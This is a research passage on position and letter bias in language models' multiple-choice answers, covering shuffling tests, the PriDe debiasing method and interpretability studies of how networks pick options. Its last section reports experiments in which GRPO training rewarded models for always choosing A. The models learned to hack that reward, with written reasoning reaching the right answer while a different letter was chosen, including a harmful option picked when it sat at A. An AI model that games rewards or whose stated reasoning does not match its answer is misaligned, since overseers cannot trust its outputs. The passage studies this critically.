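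GPT-3.5 was also one of the clearer cases. LLaMA-30B, Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced preference after the letters were removed. In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, recall became slightly more uneven across answer positions on two of the three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the letter and slot preferences had been offsetting each other. In the additive model, a bonus of 1 for the letter A and a penalty of 1 for the first slot cancel exactly, so the language model looks unbiased until the letters are removed.

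Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on 11 models. The change in bias varied so much between models that they could not rule out an effect of the slot, and they called the test inconclusive. They then replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order, such as a section sign and a Cyrillic letter, and shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. The bias still changed unpredictably. They say they could not measure how much the label and the slot each contribute.

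Some of that unpredictability may be noise. The test with rare symbols used three MMLU subjects with about 300 questions in total, or 75 for each symbol. At these models' accuracy of around 35 to 40%, chance alone would make the standard deviation of the recalls 4 or 5 points, so a shift of a few points between conditions is weak evidence of a real difference.

The unevenness of the recalls can also rise or fall because an edit made the question harder to read, so comparing it between conditions doesn't cleanly measure either preference. On the full benchmark, replacing the letters with new symbols lowered the accuracy of every model that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, and most of them became more biased. The additive model predicts this increase in bias even if the preferences don't change, because the same bonus has more effect when the content score is lower. Shuffling also lowered accuracy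 in Zheng and colleagues' tests, from 67.2% to 63.9% for GPT-3.5.

### Keeping the places and changing the symbols

Zheng and colleagues also tried other symbols with GPT-3.5. The standard deviation was 6.8 points for lower-case letters, 3.8 for digits and 8.1 for letters in brackets, compared with 5.5 for ordinary letters. They count the lack of a clear reduction as support for their explanation, but a preference for the third slot would also persist if the symbols changed. We need to know which option benefits from the imbalance, and the standard deviation only measures its size.

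*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports how often models chose each slot when they saw four answer options but not the question. It used 400 questions from the examination for Ukrainian judges. These came from a set that Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly couldn't answer from the options alone, so the wording of the options gave models few clues. The labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits, always in their normal order.

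Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first slot 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, where an even spread would give 25%. It chose the last slot 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of the time. Ovcharov concludes that the bias depends mainly on position and secondarily on the label. If we treat the choice rates as probabilities, the last slot's advantage over the first is about 1.5 logits with Latin letters, 1.6 with Cyrillic letters and 1.2 with digits. Changing the symbols therefore shifts the preference by only a few tenths of a logit, so most of the preference depends on position.

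However, avoiding the first symbol in a sequence would explain the results just as well as avoiding the first slot, because the Latin A, the Cyrillic А and the digit 1 are different tokens but each is the first symbol in its sequence. The experiment does rule out an aversion specific to the Latin letter A.

Ovcharov also tests whether content has any influence by putting the right answer in each slot in turn. If the model ignores content, its accuracy for a slot equals how often it picks that slot, so the four accuracies add up to 100%. For Sonnet 4.6, they ranged from 12.2% in the first slot to 65.0% in the last and added up to 142.7%, so it was using content as well as position, even with the question hidden. GPT-5.6 chose the slots almost evenly, and its accuracies added up to 200.9%.

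Other models in the study had different preferences. Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the items, Pixtral Large chose B 46% of the time, and Ministral 8B chose A only 2% of the time. The result for Llama is odd, because it was the most balanced of the twelve models when Buchanan and Foster offered it two identical portfolios. The two tests differ in language, subject and number of options, and any of these might explain the discrepancy. A position preference measured on one kind of question may not hold for another.

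*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) compared letter labels with labels that have no order. The model Qwen3-VL-4B chose the best of three or four candidate images for each of 300 prompts, seeing each set in three rotated orders. With letters as labels, it picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% if it had chosen evenly. With two-character codes unrelated to the order, it picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, so the preference did not depend on the letter A or on the first symbol in a sequence.

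In a separate test, again with letters, Seo showed each set of four images in all four rotations. The four slots received 52.5%, 20.4%, 14.4% and 12.8% of the answers, while an even split would be 25% each. This decline suggests that the preference depends on distance from the start, since the last image gets no advantage.

This is the clearest evidence here for a slot preference, but it comes from one small model choosing among images. The 8B model from the same family picked the first image in 27.3% of calls, almost exactly the even rate, yet its choice changed with the order on 43.0% of prompts. Reordering can therefore change a model's choice even if the model has no favourite position overall, so a changed answer in a permutation test does not prove a positional shortcut.

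Seo's data also allow a rough check of the additive model, which predicts that position matters most when the candidates are nearly equal. The 4B model's choice changed on 62.8% of prompts where people had rated the images most alike, and on 53.6% where the ratings were furthest apart. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Human ratings may be a poor stand-in for $c$, however, because the model may distinguish sharply between images that people rate alike.

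The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Letters clearly influenced GPT-3.5, while the 4B image model favored the first slot whatever its label. Sonnet 4.6 seems to behave more like the image model, with some influence from the symbols. I see no reason to expect one explanation to hold for all models.

### What PriDe recovers

Zheng and colleagues' method for removing the preference, PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation"), estimates how much a model favours each label without needing to know the right answers. The derivation shows why this estimate is not a measure of letter preference, though it can be mistaken for one.

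Number the labels in their usual order, so that label $i$ is always in slot $i$. Let $I$ be one ordering of the contents, and let $f_I(i)$ be the content that it places beside label $i$. Under the additive model, the log-probability of answering with label $i$ is

$$\log P_I(i) = \lambda_i + \sigma_i + c_{f_I(i)} - \log Z_I$$

where $Z_I$ is the sum that makes the probabilities in that ordering add up to 1. Now average over the four rotations. Every content appears beside every label exactly once, so the content terms average to the same number for each label:

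$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_I \log P_I(i) = \lambda_i + \sigma_i + \frac{1}{4}\sum_j c_j - \frac{1}{4}\sum_I \log Z_I$$

The last two terms don't depend on $i$, so they cancel when the averages are turned back into probabilities:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{e^{\lambda_i+\sigma_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda_k+\sigma_k}}$$

The remainder is the sum of the label preference and the slot preference. In the example with the bonus of 1.5, the estimate is 60% for A and 13% for each of the other letters, whether the bonus is attached to the letter, to the slot or partly to each. An estimate that favours A is therefore no evidence of a preference for the letter itself. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate mixes the two. They base their argument that the preference is for the letter on the shuffling and removal tests.

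Correcting answers requires only the sum. PriDe divides each observed probability by the estimate and rescales. In the example with the right answer in slot three, this raises that answer's probability from 30% to 48% and puts the other three at about 17% each, which are the probabilities a model without the bonus would have given.

The method also needs little extra compute. Zheng and colleagues estimate the preference from about 5% of the questions and apply the average to the rest. With four options, this takes about 1.15 times as much compute as asking every question once, compared with 4 times for rotating every question. The estimates were stable when based on 2% to 20% of the questions, and they carried over reasonably well between subjects. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, as expected under the additive model.

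PriDe assumes that the content scores stay the same when the options move. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) found signs that they change. It measured how often a model picked the wrong option closest in meaning to the right answer. For Claude 3 Haiku, the rate was 43.6% when the two were adjacent and 33.4% when they were apart. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 38.6% in the ordinary order to 44.4% when the two were kept apart. An option's neighbours can evidently affect its score, so the additive model is only an approximation.

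Rotating the letters as well as the contents would separate the preferences. Four rotations of each give 16 prompts, in which every letter appears in every slot and with every content equally often. Averaging the log-probabilities for one letter over all 16 prompts leaves $\lambda$ plus a constant, and averaging them for one slot leaves $\sigma$ plus a constant. However, a list running C, D, A, B is unusual, and a model may treat it differently from a normal one.

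### Adding a fifth option

Even those 16 prompts could not show whether a model preferred the fourth slot or the last one. Testing that requires lists of different lengths, and SCOPE has results for lists of four and five options. Jeong and colleagues tested eight models with 1,000 prompts that had no meaningful content. In each prompt, they told the model that it must choose one option, asked which it would pick, and listed random letters as the options. They then recorded how often the models chose each position.

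With no content, every $c$ is the same, so the choice rates depend only on $\lambda + \sigma$. If the additive model is right, these prompts and PriDe should give the same estimate. They may differ in practice, because rewording a choice can change a model's preference a lot, as Buchanan and Foster found with portfolios.

All eight models are old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and Llama 3 in two sizes. The table lists the favoured positions that Jeong and colleagues report for the seven models they describe in both settings.

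| Model | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | First | First |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First | First |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | First | First |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First | Fourth or last |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Last, also third | Fourth or last |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Last, also third | Middle |

Four of the seven models favoured the first option in both settings. Their preference seems to depend on position from the start of the list, because the first option is fourth from the end in one setting and fifth in the other. The first option is labelled A in both settings, so the comparison cannot show whether these models prefer the first slot or the letter A.

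Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro are the models whose results could show whether a preference for the bottom option stays at D or moves to E when a fifth option is added. Haiku's result is given as "fourth or last", which covers both outcomes. Gemini's preference moved towards the middle rather than following the end of the list, which fits a preference for the third of four options better than one for the last. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the extra option moved the preference from the top of the list to the bottom. If the new favourite is the last option, a strong preference for the letter E or the fifth slot would explain the move, since a list of four contains neither. If it is the fourth, fixed preferences for letters and for slots counted from the start cannot explain the move, because the model preferred the first option to the fourth in the shorter list.

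The models may not have seen distinct letters in these tests, because SCOPE removes the labels or makes them all identical before it evaluates a model. If the prompts without content also lacked distinct labels, the comparison is only between a preference for the fourth slot and a preference for the last one.

Jeong and colleagues varied the labels in a preliminary test on MMLU. They measured how unevenly Claude 3 Haiku chose between positions, using a divergence that is zero when it chooses all positions equally often. Removing the labels lowered the divergence from 0.0191 to 0.0101 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 67.1%. Haiku's preference therefore seems to depend only partly on the labels.

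When Jeong and colleagues removed the labels and also randomized the order, Haiku's choices became nearly even, but its accuracy fell to 23.8%, about what guessing would give. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 84.9% to 25.5%. They interpret these scores as the models' real knowledge without the biases, which is hard to believe because Haiku still got 64.6% right when only the order was randomized. More likely, the combination broke the link between the model's answers and the scoring key, so the even spread is not evidence that the preference had disappeared.

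Newer models would be better subjects for this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned strongly towards the last of four options in Ovcharov's study, and Claude Sonnet 5 may do so in Chauhan's system. Adding a fifth option that is plainly wrong would show whether their choices stay at D or move to E. If they stay at D, rotating the letters on the same lists would show whether the models prefer the letter or the fourth slot.

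## How does a network choose an option and turn it into a letter?

Reordering the options and swapping the letters tests a model using only its outputs. Researchers who have the model's weights can also trace how it gets from the options in the prompt to the letter in its answer. If the network picks the option at one point and the letter at another, a preference could arise at either point, and intervening at the right one could show where it arises.

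### Reading and changing a network's internal state

Language models of this kind are transformers, stacks of a few dozen layers. For every token in the prompt, the network keeps a vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. In layer $\ell$, the vector at token $i$ becomes

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $m$ is the output of an MLP, which processes each token separately, and $a$ is the combined output of the attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current token $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for each token $j$ it can draw on, then weights token $j$ in proportion to $e^{q_i \cdot k_j}$. The head "attends" to the tokens with the largest weights.

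Information flows only forward through the text. In the question about plants, the vector at the letter C can't contain anything about carbon dioxide, because those words come later. The line break after the option is the first place where the network has processed both the letter and the whole option. The network produces its answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt, so any information that determines the answer has to reach that token.

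Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a property from these vectors, such as which option is right. In activation patching, they copy part of the network's internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another and check whether the answer changes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers need an intervention such as patching to show that the network uses it.

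### Finding the content, then the letter

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of a large model, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 68% on MMLU when answering by letter and 65% when scored on the text of the answers. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% with letters, about chance, and 32% with text. The smaller model seems to have had some knowledge that it couldn't turn into a letter.

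Of the large model's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct effect towards the right letter. Patching those 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen topics. Lieberum and colleagues describe two kinds of attention heads that act in sequence. Content gatherers attend from the last token to the text of the right option and bring back information about it. Correct-letter heads then use that information to attend to the option's label and copy the letter into the output. The account of the content gatherers is preliminary because it doesn't explain how they find the right option.

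A correct-letter head must match the chosen option to its label. The researchers found that three dimensions of the query and key vectors were enough for this, and guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". To test this, they replaced the labels A to D with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P. Patching then recovered only a third to a half of the performance at stake, so the encoding seems to depend partly on an option's place in the list and partly on the familiar letters. It doesn't seem to depend on position in the context, because patching worked between prompts of different lengths, where the labels were at different distances from the start.

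Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a similar sequence in smaller open models. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, they copied the last token's vector from one prompt into another that had the right answer in a different slot. The model's choice changed at layer 24, and a single attention head there was responsible. Later layers mostly raised the logit of the letter already chosen.

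When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and only switched to the right symbols at layer 29. Layer 29 also mattered when the researchers kept the right answer in its slot and changed the labels from letters to digits. They suggest in a footnote that layer 24 encodes the answer's place and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that place.

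### The winner's place is readable before its letter

Those experiments on Olmo patched only the last token, and the network may have chosen an option at an earlier token. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) therefore looks at earlier tokens in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. It uses 2,365 school science questions with four options each, and 100 questions that contain their own answer, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?"

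They first trained a probe on the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. The probe predicted poorly in early layers and well from the middle layers on. When trained only on science questions, it also identified the right option in every colour question, across the middle and late layers of both models. The networks evidently mark each option as right or wrong as they process the list.

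A second probe was trained to identify which of the four options the model had chosen. It worked in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the tokens of the answer cue, it worked only in late layers.

The probe's training data kept the letters in their usual order, so the probe could have been reading either the slot or the letter. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels and left the option texts in order. In the question about plants, the list might run B (oxygen), D (nitrogen), A (carbon dioxide), C (helium). A probe that reads the winner's slot still reports the third option, while a probe that reads the letter reports A.

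Wong and colleagues scored the same probes, without retraining, against both the option's slot and its letter. At the line break after the last option, the probes' predictions matched the slot in the middle layers, while their accuracy on the letter collapsed in every layer. At the answer cue, the predictions late in the network matched the letter instead. The researchers conclude that the model first selects an option and later attaches the letter to it.

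The two models encode the list differently. In both, the vectors at the label tokens are grouped by their place in the list. After the shuffle, Llama's groups still mostly followed the order of the options, but Qwen's arrangement changed considerably, which suggests that Qwen mixes list order with alphabetical order. If so, swapping the letters might affect the two models' answers differently even if their preferences were equally strong. But Wong and colleagues did not measure position bias, and both models are small and answered without reasoning first.

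### Which of these signals affect the answer?

The researchers patched the part of the vector that the second probe reads. This hardly changed the answer when they did it early, at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer", and changed it sharply only at the opening bracket just before the letter. The early record of the winner may therefore be a by-product that the network never uses. Or the network may use it but have a backup, since it could work out the winner again from the marks after the individual options.

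Changing those marks did affect the answer. Wong and colleagues paired each prompt with a copy in which two options had swapped either their labels or their contents, so that the right letter changed. They then edited only the component along the first probe's direction, at the line breaks after the two options. They scored the effect as

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

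where $\ell$ is the logit of the original prompt's right letter, "clean" is the run on that prompt and "corrupt" is the run on the copy. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. Moving the marks between options with the same label scored 0.87 and 0.75 in Llama, for swapped labels and swapped contents, and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen.

Moving the marks between options with the same content scored about zero in three cases and −0.28 in the fourth. Wong and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the mark is tied to the label. A simpler explanation is that the mark means only "this option is right", with no letter in it. That would produce much the same scores, because the right content is right in both prompts and should carry the same mark in both, so copying the mark across should change nothing.

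The letter still seems to be available at the line break in some other form. In the pairs with swapped labels, the researchers also copied the whole line-break vector from one option to another with the same content. This scored 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen, so the models largely went back to the letter from the original prompt. Each line break may therefore hold the option's content, mark and letter, and a component at the last token would only have to select the right line break.

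### Heads that copy the option they attend to

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) identified heads that work roughly this way, while studying why a persuasive passage makes a model give up a correct answer. They ran Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B on questions with a misleading passage and on the same questions with a neutral sentence in its place. Then they patched one component at a time from the neutral run into the persuaded run.

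Only a few heads in the middle layers, which Sun and colleagues call decision heads, made much difference. They attend from the last token mainly to the line breaks at the ends of the options, and copy forward the identity of whichever option they attend to. The strongest in Llama was head 24 of layer 17. Restoring only this head's attention pattern, and not the information at the places it attended to, raised the probability of the right answer by 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 for restoring its whole output. Most of the head's effect therefore comes from where it attends, and it does little reasoning of its own.

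That attention depends largely on a single direction in the vectors at the ends of the options, which the paper calls a routing feature. Adding to this feature at one option made each model choose that option more often. Heads in earlier layers change the feature after attending to keywords in the persuasive passage. Wong and colleagues' mark for a correct option is also a one-dimensional signal at the line breaks that changes the answer. The two signals could be the same, but the studies used different models, so checking would require comparing the directions in one network.

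The heads also matter when no one is trying to persuade the model. In another test, the researchers gave the models 500 pairs of prompts in which added evidence changed the right answer from "cannot be determined" to a definite one. They copied one head's output at a time from the prompt with the evidence into the prompt without it. Llama's head 24 had the largest effect of all 1,024 heads and changed the answer to the definite one in 44.6% of pairs. Gemma's strongest head did so in 47.4%. Qwen's strongest head did so in only 6.0%, because the model still strongly favoured "cannot be determined" after the change.

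Sun and colleagues compare their decision heads with Chinchilla's content gatherers because both attend to the ends of the options, whereas correct-letter heads attend to the labels. The decision heads encode the chosen option, with four distinct clusters for A to D. Only a test with shuffled labels could show whether these clusters represent letters or positions.

### Order as a pointer

Tracking slots is useful to a network because it must link items for the length of one prompt. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", it has to connect pie with Ann, and facts stored during training don't help. Researchers call this binding. Linking the letter C to the option "carbon dioxide" is the same kind of problem.

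Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the network gives linked items a shared tag, called a binding ID. The vectors for the $k$-th entity and its attribute each contain their own content and the tag $k$. To answer a question about an entity, the network retrieves the attribute with the matching tag. When they swapped the stored vectors of two attributes, the network still paired each attribute with its original entity, so retrieval followed the tag rather than the vector's position in the text.

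The tag seems to come mainly from the order in which items are mentioned. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a small subspace of the vectors that mostly encodes this order, and showed that changing a vector within that subspace changes which items the model pairs. This is compatible with the swapping result, because the network can assign a tag by order as it reads, and the tag then stays with the vector when researchers move the vector. Dai and colleagues tested only questions that name an entity and ask for its attribute, and did not identify the components that create or use the tag.

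*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) later reported a subspace for such links that stayed stable when the experimenters shuffled or removed parts of the text. Steering the model along this subspace still changed the output.

Order is not the only pointer that networks use, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed with a neat experiment. One prompt links Ann to ale, Joe to jam, Pete to pie and Tim to tea, in that order, and asks about Tim. Another links Joe to ale, Ann to pie, Pete to jam and Tim to tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the second prompt into the first, just before the layers where retrieval starts. The model's answer then depends on what that vector contains:

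- If it contains a place, it points to the second pair, and the model answers "jam".
- If it contains the name in the question, Ann, the model answers "ale", her partner in the first prompt.
- If it contains a direct pointer to the answer, the model answers "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval. They found a mixture of all three in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 pairs or triples in the prompt, positional retrieval dominated at the start and end of the list in Gemma 2 2B. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the remaining errors were neighbouring items. A formula combining the three kinds of retrieval had 95% agreement with the network's next-token probabilities.

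The result suggests why order should be useful in multiple-choice questions, although it came from a different kind of task. To retrieve the letter lexically, the network would need the vector at C to contain "carbon dioxide", which is impossible because the letter comes first. It can instead use the option's place in the list, or a direct pointer to the letter, or the line break, where information about the letter and content is combined. Place should be fairly reliable with only four options.

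An internal code for place is therefore not enough to show that a model uses a positional shortcut. A model that answers the question about plants correctly in every order may well encode "third" when carbon dioxide is third and "second" when the list is reversed. The channels that track the cheese in the maze network also encode a place, and they help the mouse reach the cheese. If a model used a shortcut, the code or the final letter would stay the same when the content moved.

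A probe that accurately reads option positions might have found part of the mechanism the model uses to answer correctly. Deleting all the information it reads could leave the model unable to connect an option with its letter. An internal representation of position is evidence of a shortcut only if it favours one position when the options' contents give no reason to.

### Where a preference could enter

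The experiments suggest that a preference could arise at any of three steps, though the boundaries between the steps are rough. The preference would leave different evidence depending on the step where it arose.

| Step | What a preference would look like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the options | The same text gets a stronger mark in one slot than in another | Put identical text in every slot and compare the marks |
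| Selecting the winner | The marks are equal, but the decision heads attend more to one slot | Set the marks to the same value and measure the attention |
| Emitting the letter | The network selects the right option but outputs another option's letter | Shuffle the labels and compare the selected slot with the answer |

Knowing where in the network a preference arises would not settle whether it is for a letter or a slot. The slot bonus in the additive model could arise when the network scores the options or selects one. It could also arise at the last step, because correct-letter heads find labels partly by their place in the list.

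Scoring is a plausible source of positional bias because the network finishes reading the first option before it has seen any other, and the last after it has seen them all. Wong and colleagues found that the vectors at the first label were distinct from those at the other labels in both of their models. They suggest that the network has nothing yet to compare the first option with, and that later labels also carry some information about whether an earlier option was right. Reading in one direction would produce such differences without any reward for choosing a particular position. But a distinct vector does not necessarily make the network favour that option, and no experiment here links the two.

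A higher routing feature makes the decision heads favour an option, so a feature that was always slightly higher in the first slot would produce a preference for that slot. The evidence shows only that a preference could arise this way during selection. Sun and colleagues randomized the order of the answers and did not look for this effect.

There is more evidence on the last step. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found heads that mostly attended to one letter, whichever answer was right. Most of the 13 MLPs they identified also helped mainly when one or two particular letters were correct. These parts can balance each other out, so the model as a whole isn't necessarily biased towards any letter.

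A preference can also appear inside a network and disappear before the output. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 1.5B favoured A at layer 20 on questions it answered correctly, but showed little difference between the four letters from layer 22 onwards. They suggest that the preference for A may come from its frequency in ordinary text.

The labels can cause errors at this step even when the model has no favourite letter. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions about images, rotating the options to control for their order. Some formats made the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, merge a label with the bracket before it, so the model never received the letter as a separate token. LLaVA-1.5 was 43.4 points less accurate on average with these formats, apparently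 because it failed to read the labels.

They also measured how decisively particular heads attended to one label over the next. Across four label styles, the correlation between decisiveness and accuracy was 0.93. It was similar across five styles on a second benchmark. These are very few data points, and some label styles might independently reduce both decisiveness and accuracy, but the pattern fits a weakness in turning a choice into a symbol.

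The most specific evidence for a preference at the last step comes from the old GPT-2 models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) gave them questions whose right answer was never A. GPT-2 Large answered A on 97.6% to 100% of the questions, depending on the dataset. GPT-2 XL, the largest version, answered A on 17.0% to 98.0%.

Li and Gao used the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate vectors into token logits as if they were its final output. They traced much of the preference for A to MLPs in the later layers, and within those to a few fixed vectors in the weights. One such vector in GPT-2 Large turned up in every dataset, and the tokens it promotes most include "A", "An" and "Aires". This suggests that the vector helps the network produce the letter as text, and it is hard to explain as a code for the first slot. However,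 A was always the first option in these prompts, so the slot may still have helped to activate the vector. Some attention heads also gave more weight to A's position than to that of the right answer.

Li and Gao then altered these vectors, which weakened the preference and raised accuracy. But A was always wrong in their test, so a model that never answered A would have scored 100% on the two-option questions. The higher accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-2 began to choose by content. All the GPT-2 models are smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which couldn't match answers to letters. GPT-2 may therefore choose A by default because the content of the options has little effect on which letter it picks.

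## Can reward teach a language model to choose a position?

GPT-2 learned its preference for A from ordinary text, without being rewarded for choosing it. The closest counterpart to CoinRun is an experiment by Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They rewarded language models for answering maths questions whose right answer was always option A.

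### Training with every right answer at A

The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote three wrong options for each problem, based on common procedural mistakes, and 1,266 four-option questions remained after filtering. One group of models trained with the right answer always at A. A control group trained on the same questions and options, but with the right answer shuffled among the four letters. In both training sets, the answer marked as right is always correct, so checking the questions one by one would not reveal a problem.

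Mishra and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In GRPO, the model samples several answers to the same question. Training then raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it.

The training had three stages. The models gave only a letter in the first, a letter followed by their reasoning in the second, and their reasoning followed by a letter in the third. The reward depended on the letter and the format, not on the quality of the reasoning. The researchers trained with three random seeds and tested the final models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers.

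After always-A training, Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 94% of the test questions and got 31% right. Its control chose A on 26% and got 82% right. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly the score for always answering A, while its control got about 67% right. The speed at which the preference developed during training varied a lot between models and seeds.

The larger Qwen2.5 models went through the same training and still answered mostly by content. Size can't fully explain this, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama collapsed. Unlike the CoinRun agents, which had to learn everything from the confounded levels, these models could already solve many of the problems. A model that already follows the content earns full reward on every question it can solve, so learning a new rule would add less reward.

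### Right reasoning, wrong letter

Many of the models could still do the maths after their accuracy fell. In one test question, juice box A costs 4 dollars, box B costs 5 dollars more than A, and box C costs 7 dollars more than A. The question is how much more C costs than B, and the options are A = 3, B = 4, C = 1 and D = 2. Qwen2.5-3B worked out that B costs 9 dollars and C costs 11, and concluded that the difference is 2 dollars, but chose option A instead of D.

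Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling, meaning that the written reasoning reaches the right answer but the model selects the wrong option. They measured it with a number check, which compares the final number in the reasoning with the right answer, and with a GPT-4.1-mini judge, which compares the reasoning with a verified solution. The table gives the percentage of test questions that showed decoupling on each measure, averaged over the seeds.

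| Model | Shuffled training, number check | Shuffled training, judge | Always-A training, number check | Always-A training, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 11.4 | 28.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 5.7 | 19.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
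| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7 | 31.1 | 9.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

The measures differ most for Qwen2.5-3B, where the judge found more than three times as many cases as the number check. The number check misses a sound derivation if the model writes another number after the result, such as a repeated price or the value of option A. The judge can accept such a derivation, but it may also be too lenient. For Gemma 3 1B, it found decoupling on 31.1% of questions after shuffled training, more than after always-A training. Much of the decoupling that the judge counts in small models is therefore unrelated to the confound.

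The increase over the control is therefore a better guide than the raw rate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the increase is 28 points by the number check and 31 by the judge, which is close agreement. For Qwen2.5-3B, it is 19 points by one measure and 60 by the other, and someone would have to read a sample of the answers to tell which is more accurate.

Decoupling also doesn't account for all the errors. If always-A training had left a model's reasoning intact, the share of its wrong answers that came with correct reasoning should be close to the control's accuracy. This is roughly true of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the judge found correct reasoning in 58% of the wrong answers and the control's accuracy was 67%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures are 42% and 82%, so its reasoning seems to have become worse as well, or to have shifted towards supporting A.

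### Other subjects and retraining

The models also answered 50 MMLU questions that they had not been trained on, from five subjects including biology and formal logic. Depending on the seed, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72% to 80% of these questions after always-A training and on 24% to 32% after shuffled training. One run of Qwen2.5-3B chose A on 82%, compared with 34% for its control. With 50 questions, chance can shift these percentages by more than 10 points, so the test would miss small effects. The differences in these runs are far too large to be noise.

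In another probe, the prompt requested help choosing a career and offered two options, killing people for money and earning money through honest work. After always-A training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. The original model and the control chose it in 4% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. The swap shows that always-A training had not taught the model to prefer the harmful text.

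If every other sample chose honest work, the rise from 4% to 84% is a shift of nearly 5 logits towards option A. That would be a very strong preference, but it comes from a single prompt and the most susceptible model. Qwen2.5-3B went from 4% to 26%, and most of the larger models stayed near zero. In the paper's sample answer, the model named its choice first and then gave reasoning that warned against killing people for money.

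Mishra and colleagues then tried to undo the preference with 200 more training steps on shuffled maths questions. Decoupling fell to under 1% by both measures in Qwen2.5-3B, but only to 17.8% by the number check and 25.4% by the judge in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two of the three runs of the 1.5B model still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, no less often than before the retraining, and the model still chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A. Normal accuracy on maths questions therefore does not prove that the preference has disappeared on other kinds of questions.

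### The letter, the slot and the training stages

In training and in every test that counted answers of A, the right option had both the letter A and the first slot, so the results cannot show whether the models learned the letter or the position. They may have learned neither, because a model can output the token A whatever the prompt contains without representing any option's label or place. This rule would be much simpler than the one the CoinRun agent learned, since the agent had to get past monsters to reach the end of the level.

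Retesting the trained models with shuffled letters would show whether they prefer the letter or its position in the list. If the labels were the digits 1 to 4, a model that had only learned to output A would either give an invalid answer or choose an answer by its content.

The training stages may also have favoured the shortcut. Many of these problems take several steps of arithmetic, and in the first two stages the models had to pick a letter before writing any of them down. The effect of this depends on how GRPO assigns credit. As *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) sets out, each sampled answer $i$ gets an advantage

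$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

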